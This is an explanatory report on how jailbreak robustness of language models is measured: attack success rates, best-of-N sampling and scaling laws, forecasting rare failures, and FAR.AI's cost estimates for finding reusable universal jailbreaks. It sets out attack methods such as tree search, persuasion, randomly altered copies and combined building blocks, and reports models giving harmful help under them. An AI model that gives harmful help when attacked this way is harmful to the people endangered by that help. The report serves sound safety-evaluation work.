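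The Safety Index from Artificial Analysis, which compares AI models, includes both harmful and harmless requests about the same types of harm. It combines four public evaluations (FORTRESS-AA, CyberSecEval-AA, Iris Safety-AA and OR-Bench-AA) with the company's own AA-Safety-Adversarial, which tests whether models still refuse under common attack techniques. FORTRESS, from Scale Labs, pairs every adversarial prompt with a corresponding harmless one, so a model cannot score well by responding to the subject alone.

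The index score is a weighted mean of the refusal rate on harmful requests and the compliance rate on harmless ones, with more weight on refusals because the harms are serious. If the refusal rate had twice the weight of the compliance rate, a model that refused 95% of harmful requests and answered 90% of harmless ones would score 93. A model that refused everything would score 67, and one that answered everything would score 33. The weights reflect a judgement about how many unnecessary refusals are worth accepting to prevent one harmful answer, so a hospital and a children's app might reasonably choose different weights.

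Artificial Analysis limited the first version to harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use, such as offensive cyberattacks, child abuse and weapons of mass destruction. It left out subjects where the right response depends on judgement or context, including bias, manipulation and data privacy. These limits exclude many of the doubtful requests found in broader lists, but a good score is therefore weak evidence of how a model handles ambiguous cases, where over-refusal is probably most common.

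The index also separates refusals by the API from refusals by the model. Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their developers' own services, with any filters in place. It runs open-weight models on its own computers without safety classifiers, reasoning that a motivated attacker could do the same. A proprietary model can therefore outscore an open-weight one because of its filter, even if the two models would refuse equally often without it. A company that plans to run an open-weight model behind its own filter would need to test that combination separately.

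AI4I's campaign has no harmless requests, so its results cannot show whether Fable 5 would leave those unanswered too. Anthropic's billing rules are weak evidence that its classifiers make more mistakes on cybersecurity and general harms than on some other categories. The company charges for requests blocked before any output in three categories where it measures few false positives, including biology, but those two are not among them. A direct test would put harmless requests through the same persuasion attack. If Fable 5 also left about 40% of those unanswered, its filter would probably be reacting to the style of the prompts rather than to the danger of the requests.

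## How repeated tries change the rate

An attacker who fails can usually try again, so a success rate means little without the number of tries. Studies use "attack success rate" (ASR) to mean success per query, success per attempt, or the at-least-once rate, which is the share of requests on which the attacker succeeds at least once in k tries. A try can be a query or a whole attempt.

### From one try to many

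If every try has the same chance p of success, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)^k

because (1 − p)^k is the chance that all k tries fail. With p at 1%, an attacker succeeds 9.6% of the time in 10 tries, 63% in 100 and 98% in 392.

This formula works for a single request, but it fails for a list of requests if researchers use the list's average success rate as p, because some requests are much easier to jailbreak than others. Suppose a model always gives harmful help on 20 of 100 requests and never on the other 80. Its average success rate per try is 20%, so the formula predicts success on nearly 100% of requests after 49 tries, but the attacker will still have succeeded on only those 20. Now suppose a second model always gives harmful help on 19 requests and has about a 1.2% chance per try of doing so on each of the other 81. Its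 average is also 20%, but after 49 tries the attacker can expect to have succeeded on about 56 requests.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, tested defences for Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight Google model, with 100 tries at each of 100 requests. One defence, SAGE, has the model assess a request before answering it, and it stopped 99.8% of the tries. A separate safety classifier stopped 95.6%. Yet SAGE failed at least once on more requests than the classifier did. The attacker's roughly 20 successes against SAGE covered 12 requests, while the roughly 440 against the classifier covered only 10.

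The tries also have to differ. Zhang and colleagues found that one of their own attacks had sent the same prompt 100 times to a model with randomness turned off, so the 100 tries amounted to one. They fixed this by turning randomness back on and recommend checking how many distinct responses each request produces.

### 392 tries against one

Chouldechova and colleagues describe a published comparison that mixed two of these rates. Huang and colleagues compared their own method, Generation Exploitation, with an established attack called GCG on Llama 2 13B Chat, an open-weight model from Meta. They reported success rates of 89% for their method and 31% for GCG. For GCG, they refined each prompt over 500 steps and took one response to the final version. For their own method, they sampled eight responses to each request under each of 49 settings that control how the model picks its words. A scoring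 model then chose the most promising of the 392 responses to each request for the judge.

With 392 responses, even a request that succeeds 1% of the time is almost certain to succeed at least once, so the comparison does not show which method is better. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest instead scoring GCG by the best result from 392 of its 500 intermediate prompts.

They then tested whether the settings themselves made Llama 2 easier to jailbreak. They sampled 49 responses to each of the same 100 requests under each of the 49 settings. Temperature controls how random the model's word choices are. The success rate for a single response stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the best-of-49 rate climbed with temperature. At higher temperatures, the chance of success fell for many requests, but more requests had a small chance instead of practically none. As with the two hypothetical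 models above, this hardly changed the average but made a large difference over 49 tries.

In a third experiment, the researchers sent the 160 questions from *JailbreakRadar* to Llama 2 7B Chat without a jailbreak and sampled 50 responses to each at a high temperature. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the questions. The original study reported a rate of 88% on this model for the best of its 17 jailbreaks, over about 50 tries, and rates below 60% for most of the others.

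The two judges differed, so 83% and 88% are not strictly comparable. The 83% is also a poor estimate of how often Llama 2 gives harmful help, because many of the questions were harmless and each of the 50 responses could be a false positive. Both of these problems affect the jailbreaks too, so a new attack that gets 50 tries should have to beat 50 repetitions of the plain request.

### AI4I's rates per attempt and per request

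*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* defines ASR per attempt, so its rates depend on which attempts are counted in the denominator. The last row of the table gives the possible range for a rate that Franco does not report.

| What the rate measures | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success per attempt, all attacks run | 1.96% | 0.93% | 8.19% |
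| Success per attempt, tree search and persuasion | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Success per attempt, tree search only | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Requests broken by tree search or persuasion | 8.5–11.5% | 5.0–5.4% | 8.8–16.4% |

For Opus 4.8, the first row is 1,315 jailbreaks divided by 66,954 attempts, most of which used static attacks. The second row excludes static attacks and PAIR, but it is still lower than the third because it averages tree search with persuasion, which was weaker. An attacker who can use both methods does at least as well as with the better one alone, so the average understates how well that attacker could do.

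The last row gives ranges because the two attacks may have succeeded on some of the same requests. Against Opus 4.8, tree search succeeded on 667 requests and persuasion on 235. If tree search also succeeded on all 235, the total is 667 requests, or 8.5% of the list. If the attacks had no successful requests in common, the total is 902, or 11.5%. Fable 5 has the lowest share however many requests the attacks had in common. The ranges for Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 overlap, so it is unclear which of those two models gave harmful help on more requests.

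If the two attacks had succeeded independently, at least one would have broken about 11.3% of requests for Opus 4.8 and 15.7% for Fable 5.1. The true shares are probably lower, since a request that one attack can easily disguise is likely to be easy for the other. The uncertainty is greatest where success rates are high. On the 114 requests about psychological manipulation, the two attacks succeeded 104 times in 228 attempts against Fable 5.1, so they broke between 46% and 91% of the requests. AI4I logged every attempt and could count the broken requests directly.

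Even the tree-search rate is an at-least-once rate, because each attempt can send 24 prompts or more and needs only one to work.

### How success grows with more samples

Repeating a plain request can be enough to get harmful help from smaller models. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 undisguised harmful requests to five open-weight models. When they took only the most likely response to each request, Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful help on 1.6% of the requests. When they drew 10,000 random samples per request, it gave harmful help at least once on 74.0%. The rate for Olmo 3 7B rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

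A judge's errors also accumulate over 10,000 samples. If a judge wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000, it would make at least one false alarm on 63% of requests. Angell and colleagues used a version of StrongREJECT, the judge that produced so many false positives in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, so the 74.0% may be too high. False alarms could not have been that common on Olmo's responses, since the judge flagged nothing on 82% of the requests, but it may make more mistakes on Llama's. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) found that the success rate also depended on the judge with only 100 samples per unchanged request. It was 100% with keyword matching and 50% with a language-model judge.

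The best-known measurements of growth date from 2024. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, sent models up to 10,000 randomly altered copies of each of 159 requests and checked every apparent success by hand. A single plain request succeeded 0.6% of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then a leading Anthropic model. The at-least-once rate was 41% after 100 altered copies and 78% after 10,000. On most models, the rate roughly followed a power law in the number of samples N:

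−log(ASR) = a × N^(−b)

The two figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet imply that b is about 0.28. On that curve, the rate would be 41% at 100 samples, 62% at 1,000, 78% at 10,000 and 88% at 100,000. Each tenfold increase in samples adds fewer percentage points than the one before, but the curve keeps rising toward 100%.

Power laws of this kind can arise when requests differ widely in difficulty. The easy requests fail early, and the attacker spends more and more tries on the hard ones that remain. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, a June 2026 article from Harvard's Kempner Institute, distinguish two regimes by looking at the share of requests still unbroken after k tries:

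- Polynomial: the unbroken share shrinks in proportion to k^(−ν). If ν is 0.3, ten times as many tries cut it in half.
- Exponential: the unbroken share shrinks in proportion to k^(−ν) × e^(−μk), which soon becomes much faster.

Whether the attack success rate grows polynomially or exponentially with repeated tries depends on the requests least likely to succeed. If some have almost no chance of success, they keep failing for a very long time and growth is polynomial. If an attack gives every request at least a 1% chance per try, growth is exponential. No more than 37% of requests can then be expected to still fail after 100 tries, and practically none after 1,000. In the experiments, the success rate of strong attacks grew exponentially on Llama 3.2 3B but stayed close to polynomial on a stronger OpenAI model.

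*Escaping Alignment* disputes both descriptions. Biroli found that the exponent drifts upwards as N grows, so a power law fitted to a small campaign would underestimate the success rate of a much larger one. Hughes and colleagues had seen hints of this in their forecasts, which were consistently too low for the models that turned out to be easiest to jailbreak. Biroli also argues that the exponential regime may come from using a finite list of requests. Any such list has a hardest request, and if its chance of success is above zero, the share of requests that have not yet succeeded must eventually fall exponentially, even if a larger list would have contained harder ones.

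Biroli tested this on open-weight models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. The theory covers only random variations that don't depend on the target's responses, so these curves don't apply directly to AI4I's tree search, in which each prompt depends on earlier responses.

### Where extra tries stop helping

More tries sometimes add little because the attack has already succeeded on nearly every request. In *ContextualJailbreak (2026)*, an attack succeeded within ten tries on all 50 test requests against Qwen3 8B and on 96% of them against Llama 3.1 70B, so doubling the limit to 20 made almost no difference.

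A success rate can also stop rising at a much lower level. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) optimised prompts on one small model and sent them to a larger one, Qwen3 8B. The success rate rose quickly over the first few tries, then levelled off at about 15%. They conclude that the quality of the prompts limited the rate, since further optimisation on the small model did not help against the larger one. But the test stopped after ten tries, so the rate could still rise slowly over hundreds or thousands.

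Other plateaus are artefacts of searches that stop too early. In the 2024 experiments, the success rates for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 seemed to level off at large N. Hughes and colleagues traced this to searches that stopped when the automated judge reported a success that human graders later rejected. The software never resumed those searches, so they counted as failures. AI4I's PAIR campaign against Opus 4.8 had the same flaw, and about 42% of its attempts stopped on a false success.

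### Forecasting rare failures

Researchers can rarely afford thousands of tries per request on an expensive model, so they try to predict the results from fewer. The obvious method, estimating p for each request from a small number of tries and putting it into the formula, can make a breakable request look unbreakable. A request with a 0.2% chance of success per try has an 82% chance of producing no success in 100 tries. Its estimated p would then be zero, although 1,000 tries would break it 86% of the time.

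In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) avoid this by estimating how p varies over the whole list. They assume the values follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1, and fit it to the number of successes on each request. They then treat a request with no successes as probably hard instead of certainly safe. Using 100 tries per request, they predicted the at-least-once rate at 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12.0 for the obvious method.

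Their results also show that one-try rates can rank attacks wrongly. Against GPT-4.1 mini, a method that adds trained suffixes to prompts had a higher success rate on the first try than random text changes. By the 15th try, the random changes had a higher rate, and after 1,000 tries they had succeeded on 93% of the requests, compared with 75% for the suffixes.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when the number of prompts grows, rather than the number of tries at each request. A developer may test a few hundred prompts before release, but users will send millions, and the most dangerous of those may be much worse than any in the test. The researchers estimated each test prompt's chance of producing a harmful output, then extrapolated from the ten highest values to larger sets of prompts. Their method relies on extreme value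 theory, the branch of statistics used to estimate the size of rare floods.

Of the misuse forecasts that used 900 prompts to predict the highest risk among 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is accurate enough to distinguish a one-in-a-million risk from a one-in-a-thousand risk, but not to set a precise limit. Most of these tests measured the chance of one specific harmful sentence, because estimating the chance of any useful answer takes far more samples. In a smaller test with sampled answers, 75% of forecasts were correct about whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time.

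Jones and colleagues assumed that later prompts come from the same source as the test prompts, and they did not study attackers who adapt. A forecast based on AI4I's persuasion prompts could therefore estimate the effect of sending many more prompts of the same kind, but not the effect of a new technique.

### Measuring effort instead of a fixed rate

An attack success rate (ASR) with a fixed limit on tries doesn't show how much work the attacker had to do. Ehghaghi and colleagues give the example of two models that are asked to defame a public figure. One complies on the first try and the other on the tenth. With a limit of ten tries, both have an ASR of 100%.

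They instead plot the success rate against the computation an attack uses, counting the target, the attacker and the judge. They can then read off how much computation it takes to succeed on half of the requests. In one test, they ran PAIR against two versions of Qwen3 4B, one of which had extra safety training. The ordinary version was more robust when the attack used very little computation, but the order reversed beyond a certain point, so a test at a single computation limit would have shown only one of these results. After ten tries, the attack had succeeded on 98% of requests against the ordinary version and 75% against the safety-trained one.

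Computation is an imperfect measure of effort. Each query to a larger model takes more computation, so a larger model can look harder to attack even if the attacker needs no more queries. Outsiders also do not know how much computation a closed model such as Opus 4.8 uses. *Fair ASR (2026)* therefore proposes giving every attack the same number of calls to the target. The same rule would have made AI4I's comparison of tree search with persuasion fairer. Timm and colleagues instead express effort in dollars.

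Other proposals still measure in number of tries. *Beyond Attack Success Rate (2026)* gives each success a lower score the more steps it took. This produces a single number, but a model that fails rarely and quickly can score the same as one that fails often and slowly. *Helpful to a Fault (2026)* distinguishes these two patterns by using survival analysis, a method from medical research, to estimate how the chance of a first jailbreak grows with each additional step.

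### Sampling error

Even with a fixed number of tries, a different sample of requests would give a slightly different rate. Tree search succeeded on 667 of 7,826 requests against Opus 4.8, or 8.52%. The standard error of a proportion is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 0.32 percentage points here. The 95% confidence interval extends about twice that far in each direction, from 7.9% to 9.1%. This interval accounts only for sampling error and assumes that the requests are independent. If many are near-copies of each other, the true interval is wider.

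Attempts on the same request are not independent either. Tree search and persuasion together succeeded against Opus 4.8 in 5.76% of 15,652 attempts, but those attempts covered only 7,826 requests. Treating every attempt as independent gives a margin of error of ±0.37 percentage points. The margin would be ±0.45 if the two attacks succeeded on the same requests as often as their totals allow. The problem is larger for the static attacks, which tried each request six times. Their 17 successes against Fable 5 fell in six categories and could have come from as few as six requests.

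The usual remedy is the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a new list at random from the original requests and recalculates the rate. Each request drawn must bring all its tries with it, so that related tries stay together. Zhang and colleagues resampled both the requests and the tries within each request, because both are sources of random variation.

An attack that never succeeds in testing may still succeed occasionally. If the true success rate is p, the chance of seeing no success in n independent tries is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So after n tries with no success, the true rate is probably below 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. Persuasion failed in all 504 attempts on Fable 5 with AI4I's privacy requests, so its true success rate there is probably below 0.6%. After no successes in 100 tries, the limit is 3%, or 3.6% under the stricter calculation Zhang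 and colleagues used.

The rule depends on counting n correctly. FAR.AI sent 180 technical requests to Fable 5 ten times each, without disguise, and received no harmful help. Anthropic's filter blocked every request, and a filter that blocks a prompt once will probably block an identical copy. The repetitions therefore added little information, so n should be 180 rather than 1,800, which gives a limit of about 1.7% rather than 0.17%.

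For AI4I's main results, sampling error is small compared with the effect of the judging rule. The combined rate for Opus 4.8 has a margin of error of about 0.4 points, but the rate would be 8.68% if three of the five judges had to agree and 1.37% if all five did. A list ten times as long would reduce the margin to about 0.13 points but would not narrow the gap between those two rates.

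## Measuring the cost of finding a reusable jailbreak

FAR.AI counts the techniques that work reliably and estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to find one, whereas the rates so far measure how often attempts succeed.

### Why FAR.AI counts techniques

Someone planning a serious attack usually needs help with many steps. In The Cognitive Revolution's interview *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, FAR.AI's chief executive Adam Gleave gives the example of a cyberattacker who has to find software flaws, write code that exploits them and use that code to break into computers. If a jailbreak works for only one of these steps, the attacker has to find other jailbreaks for the rest. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the UK AI Security Institute's testing, Davies describes a universal jailbreak as a recipe for consistently getting accurate, harmful information.

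A reusable jailbreak also takes less skill to use than to invent. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test*, on the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, warns that people with little skill can reuse one fixed piece of text across many requests.

A "universal" jailbreak is universal only within a domain, such as chemistry or cyber. Gleave reasons that people who write ransomware rarely build bombs, so a technique that works only for cyberattacks is still dangerous. But he also thinks the field may pay too much attention to universal jailbreaks, because a single answer about the hardest step in making a weapon could be very valuable to someone who has already worked out the rest. Still, he expects that having to find a new jailbreak for every question would deter many attackers.

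The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed grading jailbreaks by how much capability the attacker gains, how widely the jailbreak works and how easy it is to deploy (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*). FAR.AI's 75% threshold covers only how widely a jailbreak works. Its cost estimate is for finding a jailbreak, which can be much harder than deploying a published one.

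### From 67 building blocks to 1,500 attacks

Timm and colleagues assembled 67 building blocks, mostly adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums. Twenty-three of them can carry a harmful request on their own. The others add context to the request (21), change its encoding or format (17) or supply a scripted follow-up message (6). Gleave says that most of the techniques work only in combination.

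The blocks can be combined in more than 100 million valid ways. The researchers drew 1,000 combinations at random, spread evenly over the 23 request-carrying blocks. This is a tiny share of the total, but a random sample's precision depends mainly on its size. If 6% of the sample works against a model, millions of the untested combinations probably work too.

An experienced red-teamer at FAR.AI then built another 500 combinations from blocks that tend to work in practice. The red-teamer had to use the 23 request-carrying blocks about equally and did not tune the set to any model or domain. Since one person chose all 500, another expert might have done noticeably better or worse.

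Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks because each needs a long search against the live target, which would be too expensive to repeat across so many techniques and requests. They acknowledge that adaptive attacks can be especially effective against the most robust models, where static attacks tend to stall.

### The three-stage filter

Running 1,500 attacks on 360 requests and four models would take 2.16 million attempts. FAR.AI avoided most of these with a three-stage filter, which it applied separately to each technique, model and domain.

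| Stage | Requests per domain | Successes needed |
|---|---|---|
| Quick screen | 8 | 4 (50%) |
| Second screen | 24 new ones | 12 (50%) |
| Full test | All 72 | 54 (75%) |

The quick screen takes 240,000 attempts, a ninth of the full number, and only the combinations that pass it need more. It discards few techniques that would have qualified. A technique that works on 75% of requests has about a 3% chance of failing the quick screen through bad luck and a 0.2% chance of failing the second.

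The full test is much less certain for techniques near the threshold. A technique that would work on 70% of similar requests has about a one in five chance of reaching 54 out of 72. The count of universal jailbreaks therefore probably includes some that would fall slightly short on a different list of requests, and leaves out others that would pass.

The filter is also designed to discard narrow techniques. A technique that always worked on one type of weapon but never on anything else would almost certainly fail the quick screen, although it might be all that a particular attacker needed. The filter also discards techniques that work less often but would usually succeed if repeated. A technique with a 40% chance of success on every request would practically never pass the full test, which tries each request once, but an attacker who made five independent tries per request could expect to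 succeed on 92% of them.

Timm and colleagues ran the quick screen at medium reasoning for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and at high reasoning for the other two models. More reasoning usually makes a model harder to jailbreak, so this difference should have made attacks on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol slightly easier.

### The July 2026 results

The table counts each technique once if it was universal in at least one domain. The simple cost is FAR.AI's headline figure for random search. The adjusted cost comes from a more complicated formula and leaves out biology, where random search found nothing for any of the four models.

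| Model | Random search (1,000) | Expert set (500) | Simple cost | Adjusted cost by domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 | $102–206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 | $307–581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

The difference between Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro is hard to explain by chance. Under random search, the 95% confidence interval is 5.0% to 8.0% of techniques for Grok and 1.1% to 2.8% for Gemini. The older Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 also had no universal jailbreaks under either search.

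Timm and colleagues say the expert set found roughly ten times as many universal jailbreaks as random search. Because the expert set was half the size, its advantage per technique was larger, at about 12 times for Grok and 26 times for Gemini. The expert's techniques were also more likely to work in three or more domains.

Both searches ranked the ten combinations of these two models and five domains in nearly the same order by average success rate, with a rank correlation of 0.93 (1 would be identical order). Timm and colleagues conclude that the expert exploited the same weaknesses more effectively instead of finding different ones. A developer could therefore use cheap random search to locate weak domains, at least on models where it finds any jailbreaks.

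Biology was the exception for the two weaker models, apparently because both companies had built a filter for it that they had not extended to most other domains. Google's API blocked at least 97% of undisguised biology requests before Gemini wrote anything, but no more than 3% in any other domain. Grok's API blocked more than 80% of undisguised requests in biology, 39% in chemistry and under 9% elsewhere. Gleave points out that developers generally started with biology, and that safeguards take about a year of work to get ready for use.

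Defences other than blocking undisguised requests can also be effective. GPT-5.6 Sol had no universal jailbreak in chemistry, although its API blocked fewer than 3% of undisguised chemistry requests.

### From spending to a price

The simple cost is the amount FAR.AI spent on random search against a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. The published figures imply that it spent a total of about $3,650 on Grok 4.5 and $5,000 on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

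*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* puts the cost for Grok at $24 in cyber alone. Its $58 figure is the average cost of a technique that is universal in at least one domain. It wrongly describes $58 as enough to develop an attack that worked in every domain, since random search found no technique that was universal in biology.

Timm and colleagues regard the simple average as crude, since a real attacker needs only one universal jailbreak and many of those found may be variations on one idea. Their adjusted cost imagines an attacker who takes techniques from the pool in random order. The attacker tests each on eight requests, drops it if it succeeds on fewer than four, and otherwise continues to 103 requests to confirm that it works at least 75% of the time. The attacker stops at the first technique to pass. In slightly simplified notation, the expected cost is

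Cost = c × [8 + s × (103 − 8)] × (N ÷ W) × R

Here c is the average price of one attempt and s is the average chance that a technique passes the eight-request screen, so the expression in square brackets is the average number of attempts per technique. N is the number of techniques in the pool and W is the sum of their chances of passing both tests, so N ÷ W is roughly how many techniques the attacker has to try. R corrects for similar techniques.

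Suppose an attempt on a hypothetical model costs 5 cents and one technique in ten passes the screen. Testing a technique then takes 17.5 attempts on average and costs about 88 cents. If W is 50 in a pool of 1,000, the attacker tries about 20 techniques and spends $17.50. A correction factor of 4 would raise that to $70.

In calculating W, the researchers also adjust the measured success rates, treating a technique that works on 90% or more of requests as fully reliable and one that works on 50% or fewer as useless. A technique that measured exactly 75% then has a little over a one in three chance of being confirmed. The adjustment therefore gives more weight to techniques that clear the threshold comfortably.

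### The correction for similar techniques

To measure how similar two techniques are, Timm and colleagues first ignore any building block that every technique contains. They then divide the number of blocks the two have in common by the number of different blocks they use between them. Two techniques with four blocks each, two of them shared, have an overlap of 2 ÷ 6, or one third. If n techniques are equally likely to pass and every pair has the same overlap r, the correction works out as

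R = 1 + (n − 1) × r

The cost of finding a reusable jailbreak is unchanged if ten techniques are unrelated, ten times higher if they are identical, and four times higher if they overlap by one third. The researchers compare similar jailbreaks to one slightly larger needle in a haystack, which they consider harder to find than many scattered needles.

But the attacker in their formula picks techniques at random, so similarity between techniques doesn't change the average length of the search. If ten techniques in 1,000 work, the attacker will try about 91 on average to find one, whether or not the ten are alike. The correction can even produce absurd results. If all 1,000 techniques worked and every pair had an overlap of one third, the attacker would succeed on the first attempt, but the formula would give 334 attempts.

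The correction therefore tends to overstate the cost of jailbreaking weak models, where many techniques work. This may explain an odd reversal in Grok 4.5's results. Cyber is its cheapest domain by the simple average, at $24, but costs $206 by the adjusted formula, more than chemistry, explosives, or radiological and nuclear threats.

For an attacker using FAR.AI's pool, the simple average is the better estimate. With random draws, the average spending per success is also the expected spending on the first success, so it makes little difference that a real attacker needs only one. Similarity between techniques matters for other purposes. A developer may be able to block ten related techniques with one fix, and an attacker whose own collection lacks the component they share would find none of them.

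### The floor when nothing works

If no technique works, W is zero and the formula gives an infinite cost. In that case, Timm and colleagues use the rule of three and set W to about 3. With no successes in 1,000 random techniques, they can be 95% confident that fewer than three in 1,000 of the possible combinations work. An attacker drawing from the same combinations would then need to try at least 333 on average to find one that works.

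The researchers put the resulting floor at $14,200 and write that they are 95% confident an attacker would have to spend at least that much. That claim is too strong, because the floor applies to the average cost, and some attackers would get lucky and spend less. If three combinations in 1,000 worked, an attacker would have a 26% chance of finding one within the first 100, for less than a third of the average cost.

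The published floor of $14,200 is also hard to reconcile with the formula. Timm and colleagues calculate costs for a second attacker, who skips the eight-request screen and tests every technique on 103 requests. Against a model that blocks nearly every technique, the attacker who screens should need only about eight attempts per technique and pay about a thirteenth as much, yet the floor is the same for both attackers. It is also the same for all four models in every domain where nothing worked, although the price of an attempt should vary between models.

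The two attackers' minimum costs would match only if nearly every technique passed the screen, which is hard to believe of models with no universal jailbreaks. If $14,200 is the correct minimum for the attacker who skips the screen, the formula gives about $1,100 for the one who uses it. That would be 19 times Grok's simple cost of $58, instead of 245 times. Both figures are minimums, so the real difference could still be more than a hundredfold, but FAR.AI's statement that costs varied by that much depends on the higher minimum.

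### Changing the assumptions

Timm and colleagues recalculated the adjusted costs, changing one setting at a time. The number of requests in the first screen had the largest effect. The table gives the median cost across the five domains.

| Requests in the first screen | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None | $925 | $3,300 |
| 3 | $122 | $285 |
| 8 (FAR.AI's setting) | $164 | $393 |
| 30 | $323 | $979 |

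A short screen saves the attacker a lot of money because a long one wastes attempts on techniques that don't work. Finding a reusable jailbreak cost less for Grok 4.5 than for Gemini 3.1 Pro at every setting, and the estimated cost was never finite for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

Raising the 75% threshold lowered the estimated cost. Any technique that works on 90% of requests also works on at least 60%, so finding one that meets the lower threshold should never cost more. The formula gives the opposite result because confirming a 90% success rate takes about 25 samples, compared with 142 for a 60% rate.

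The order of the models stayed the same under all these changes, which is good evidence that it does not depend on the formula's settings. But every recalculation used the same building blocks, requests and judge, so a different set of attacks might produce a different order.

### What the 75% threshold can hide

Because FAR.AI's judge misses some harmful responses, even a technique that always worked would score only about 76% on average. If the misses were spread evenly, that technique would reach the passing score of 54 out of 72 about two-thirds of the time overall, but only about 8% of the time in biology, where the judge missed the most. A technique that actually worked on 90% of requests would pass about one-sixth of the time overall.

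Misses are probably less common among responses that give complete instructions, which should be easier to recognise than borderline ones. Still, a model reported as having "no universal jailbreak" could have been vulnerable to techniques that worked on most requests. Timm and colleagues could reduce this uncertainty by publishing how many techniques passed each screen against Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and the highest score any technique reached.

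A campaign can also find no universal jailbreaks even if the model gives many harmful answers. In the extreme case, all 1,500 techniques could succeed on three of the eight requests in every domain and still fail the quick screen. The count of universal jailbreaks would then be zero, even though the model had given 22,500 harmful answers in 60,000 attempts. There is no evidence that Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol came close to this, but AI4I's tree search, which used adaptive attacks and a different list of requests, did get harmful help from Fable 5 on 5% of them.

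An attempt-based rate has the opposite limitation, because it doesn't show whether an attacker has found a reusable technique. Gray Swan reports a 5.7% chance that a single attempt in chemistry breaks Gemini 4 Neon, a Google model it reported on in November 2026. That figure could come from many techniques that each work occasionally or from one that works on nearly everything, and only the latter would give an attacker a reusable tool.

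FAR.AI acknowledges several limits of its measure. The costs assume an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit, so they are more useful for comparing models than as actual prices. The tests did not check whether the harmful answers were correct, and FAR.AI deliberately held some attacks back. It calls the leaderboard a floor and warns that a model with no universal jailbreaks is not certified as secure.

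The dollar figures also leave out the attacker's time, which may be the larger expense against a strong model. Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution that a determined expert would need weeks to break OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. The UK AI Security Institute measures difficulty by how long experts take. Davies reports that the institute found universal jailbreaks for every system it tested, and that the time needed rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours for some models over six months. Expert time includes adaptive work that FAR.AI's random search excludes, but it depends on the experts and what they already know.

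The July results do not cover models released since then. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reports a separate test that November, in which the model complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests but with up to 99.4% when the testers used a single reusable technique. Version 1 of the leaderboard also left out open-weight models. Gleave says FAR.AI has never needed more than a few hours to break one and is still working out a fair standard for them.

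## Comparing models and releases

A lower attack success rate (ASR) does not always mean a safer model, because published ASRs often measure different things. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to calling a new medical treatment better because more of its patients survived for two years than survived for three years on the old one. The mismatch is harder to notice with ASRs.

### Two conditions and seven checks

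Chouldechova and colleagues treat a reported rate as an estimate of the probability that an attack succeeds, which researchers cannot observe directly. That probability is well defined only if researchers specify what counts as success, which requests an attacker might make, what resources the attacker has and how to combine repeated tries.

A comparison of two rates is sound if it meets two conditions. The first, conceptual coherence, requires the two underlying probabilities to be the same kind of quantity. The comparison of 392 tries with one try failed this condition. The second, measurement validity, requires each rate to accurately measure its own probability, which is impossible if the list is full of harmless questions. A precisely defined test can still be invalid. For example, anyone could exactly apply a rule that counts every response containing the word "hibiscus" as harmful,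 but the result would not measure safety.

For a comparison of two models, the conditions translate into seven checks:

- Requests: both models face the same list, and the requests on it are really harmful.
- Attacks: both face the same methods in the same proportions.
- Attacker: the same attacker model writes the prompts.
- Budget: each attempt can use the same number of queries, and errors or false alarms don't end attempts on one model sooner.
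- Settings: both models run with known filters and comparable reasoning settings, on known dates.
- Judge: the same judge grades both models and makes similar errors on each.
- Unit: both rates count the same thing, such as successes per attempt.

Settings are easy to overlook because a developer can change a model's safeguards without changing its name. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model, with some safeguards lifted for Mythos. Fable 5 came out on June 9, 2026, and had a new classifier by July 1. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that this classifier blocks one jailbreak technique in over 99% of cases. In August, Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*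 (Constantin, 2026). Tests of Fable 5 in June and September would therefore cover different safeguards.

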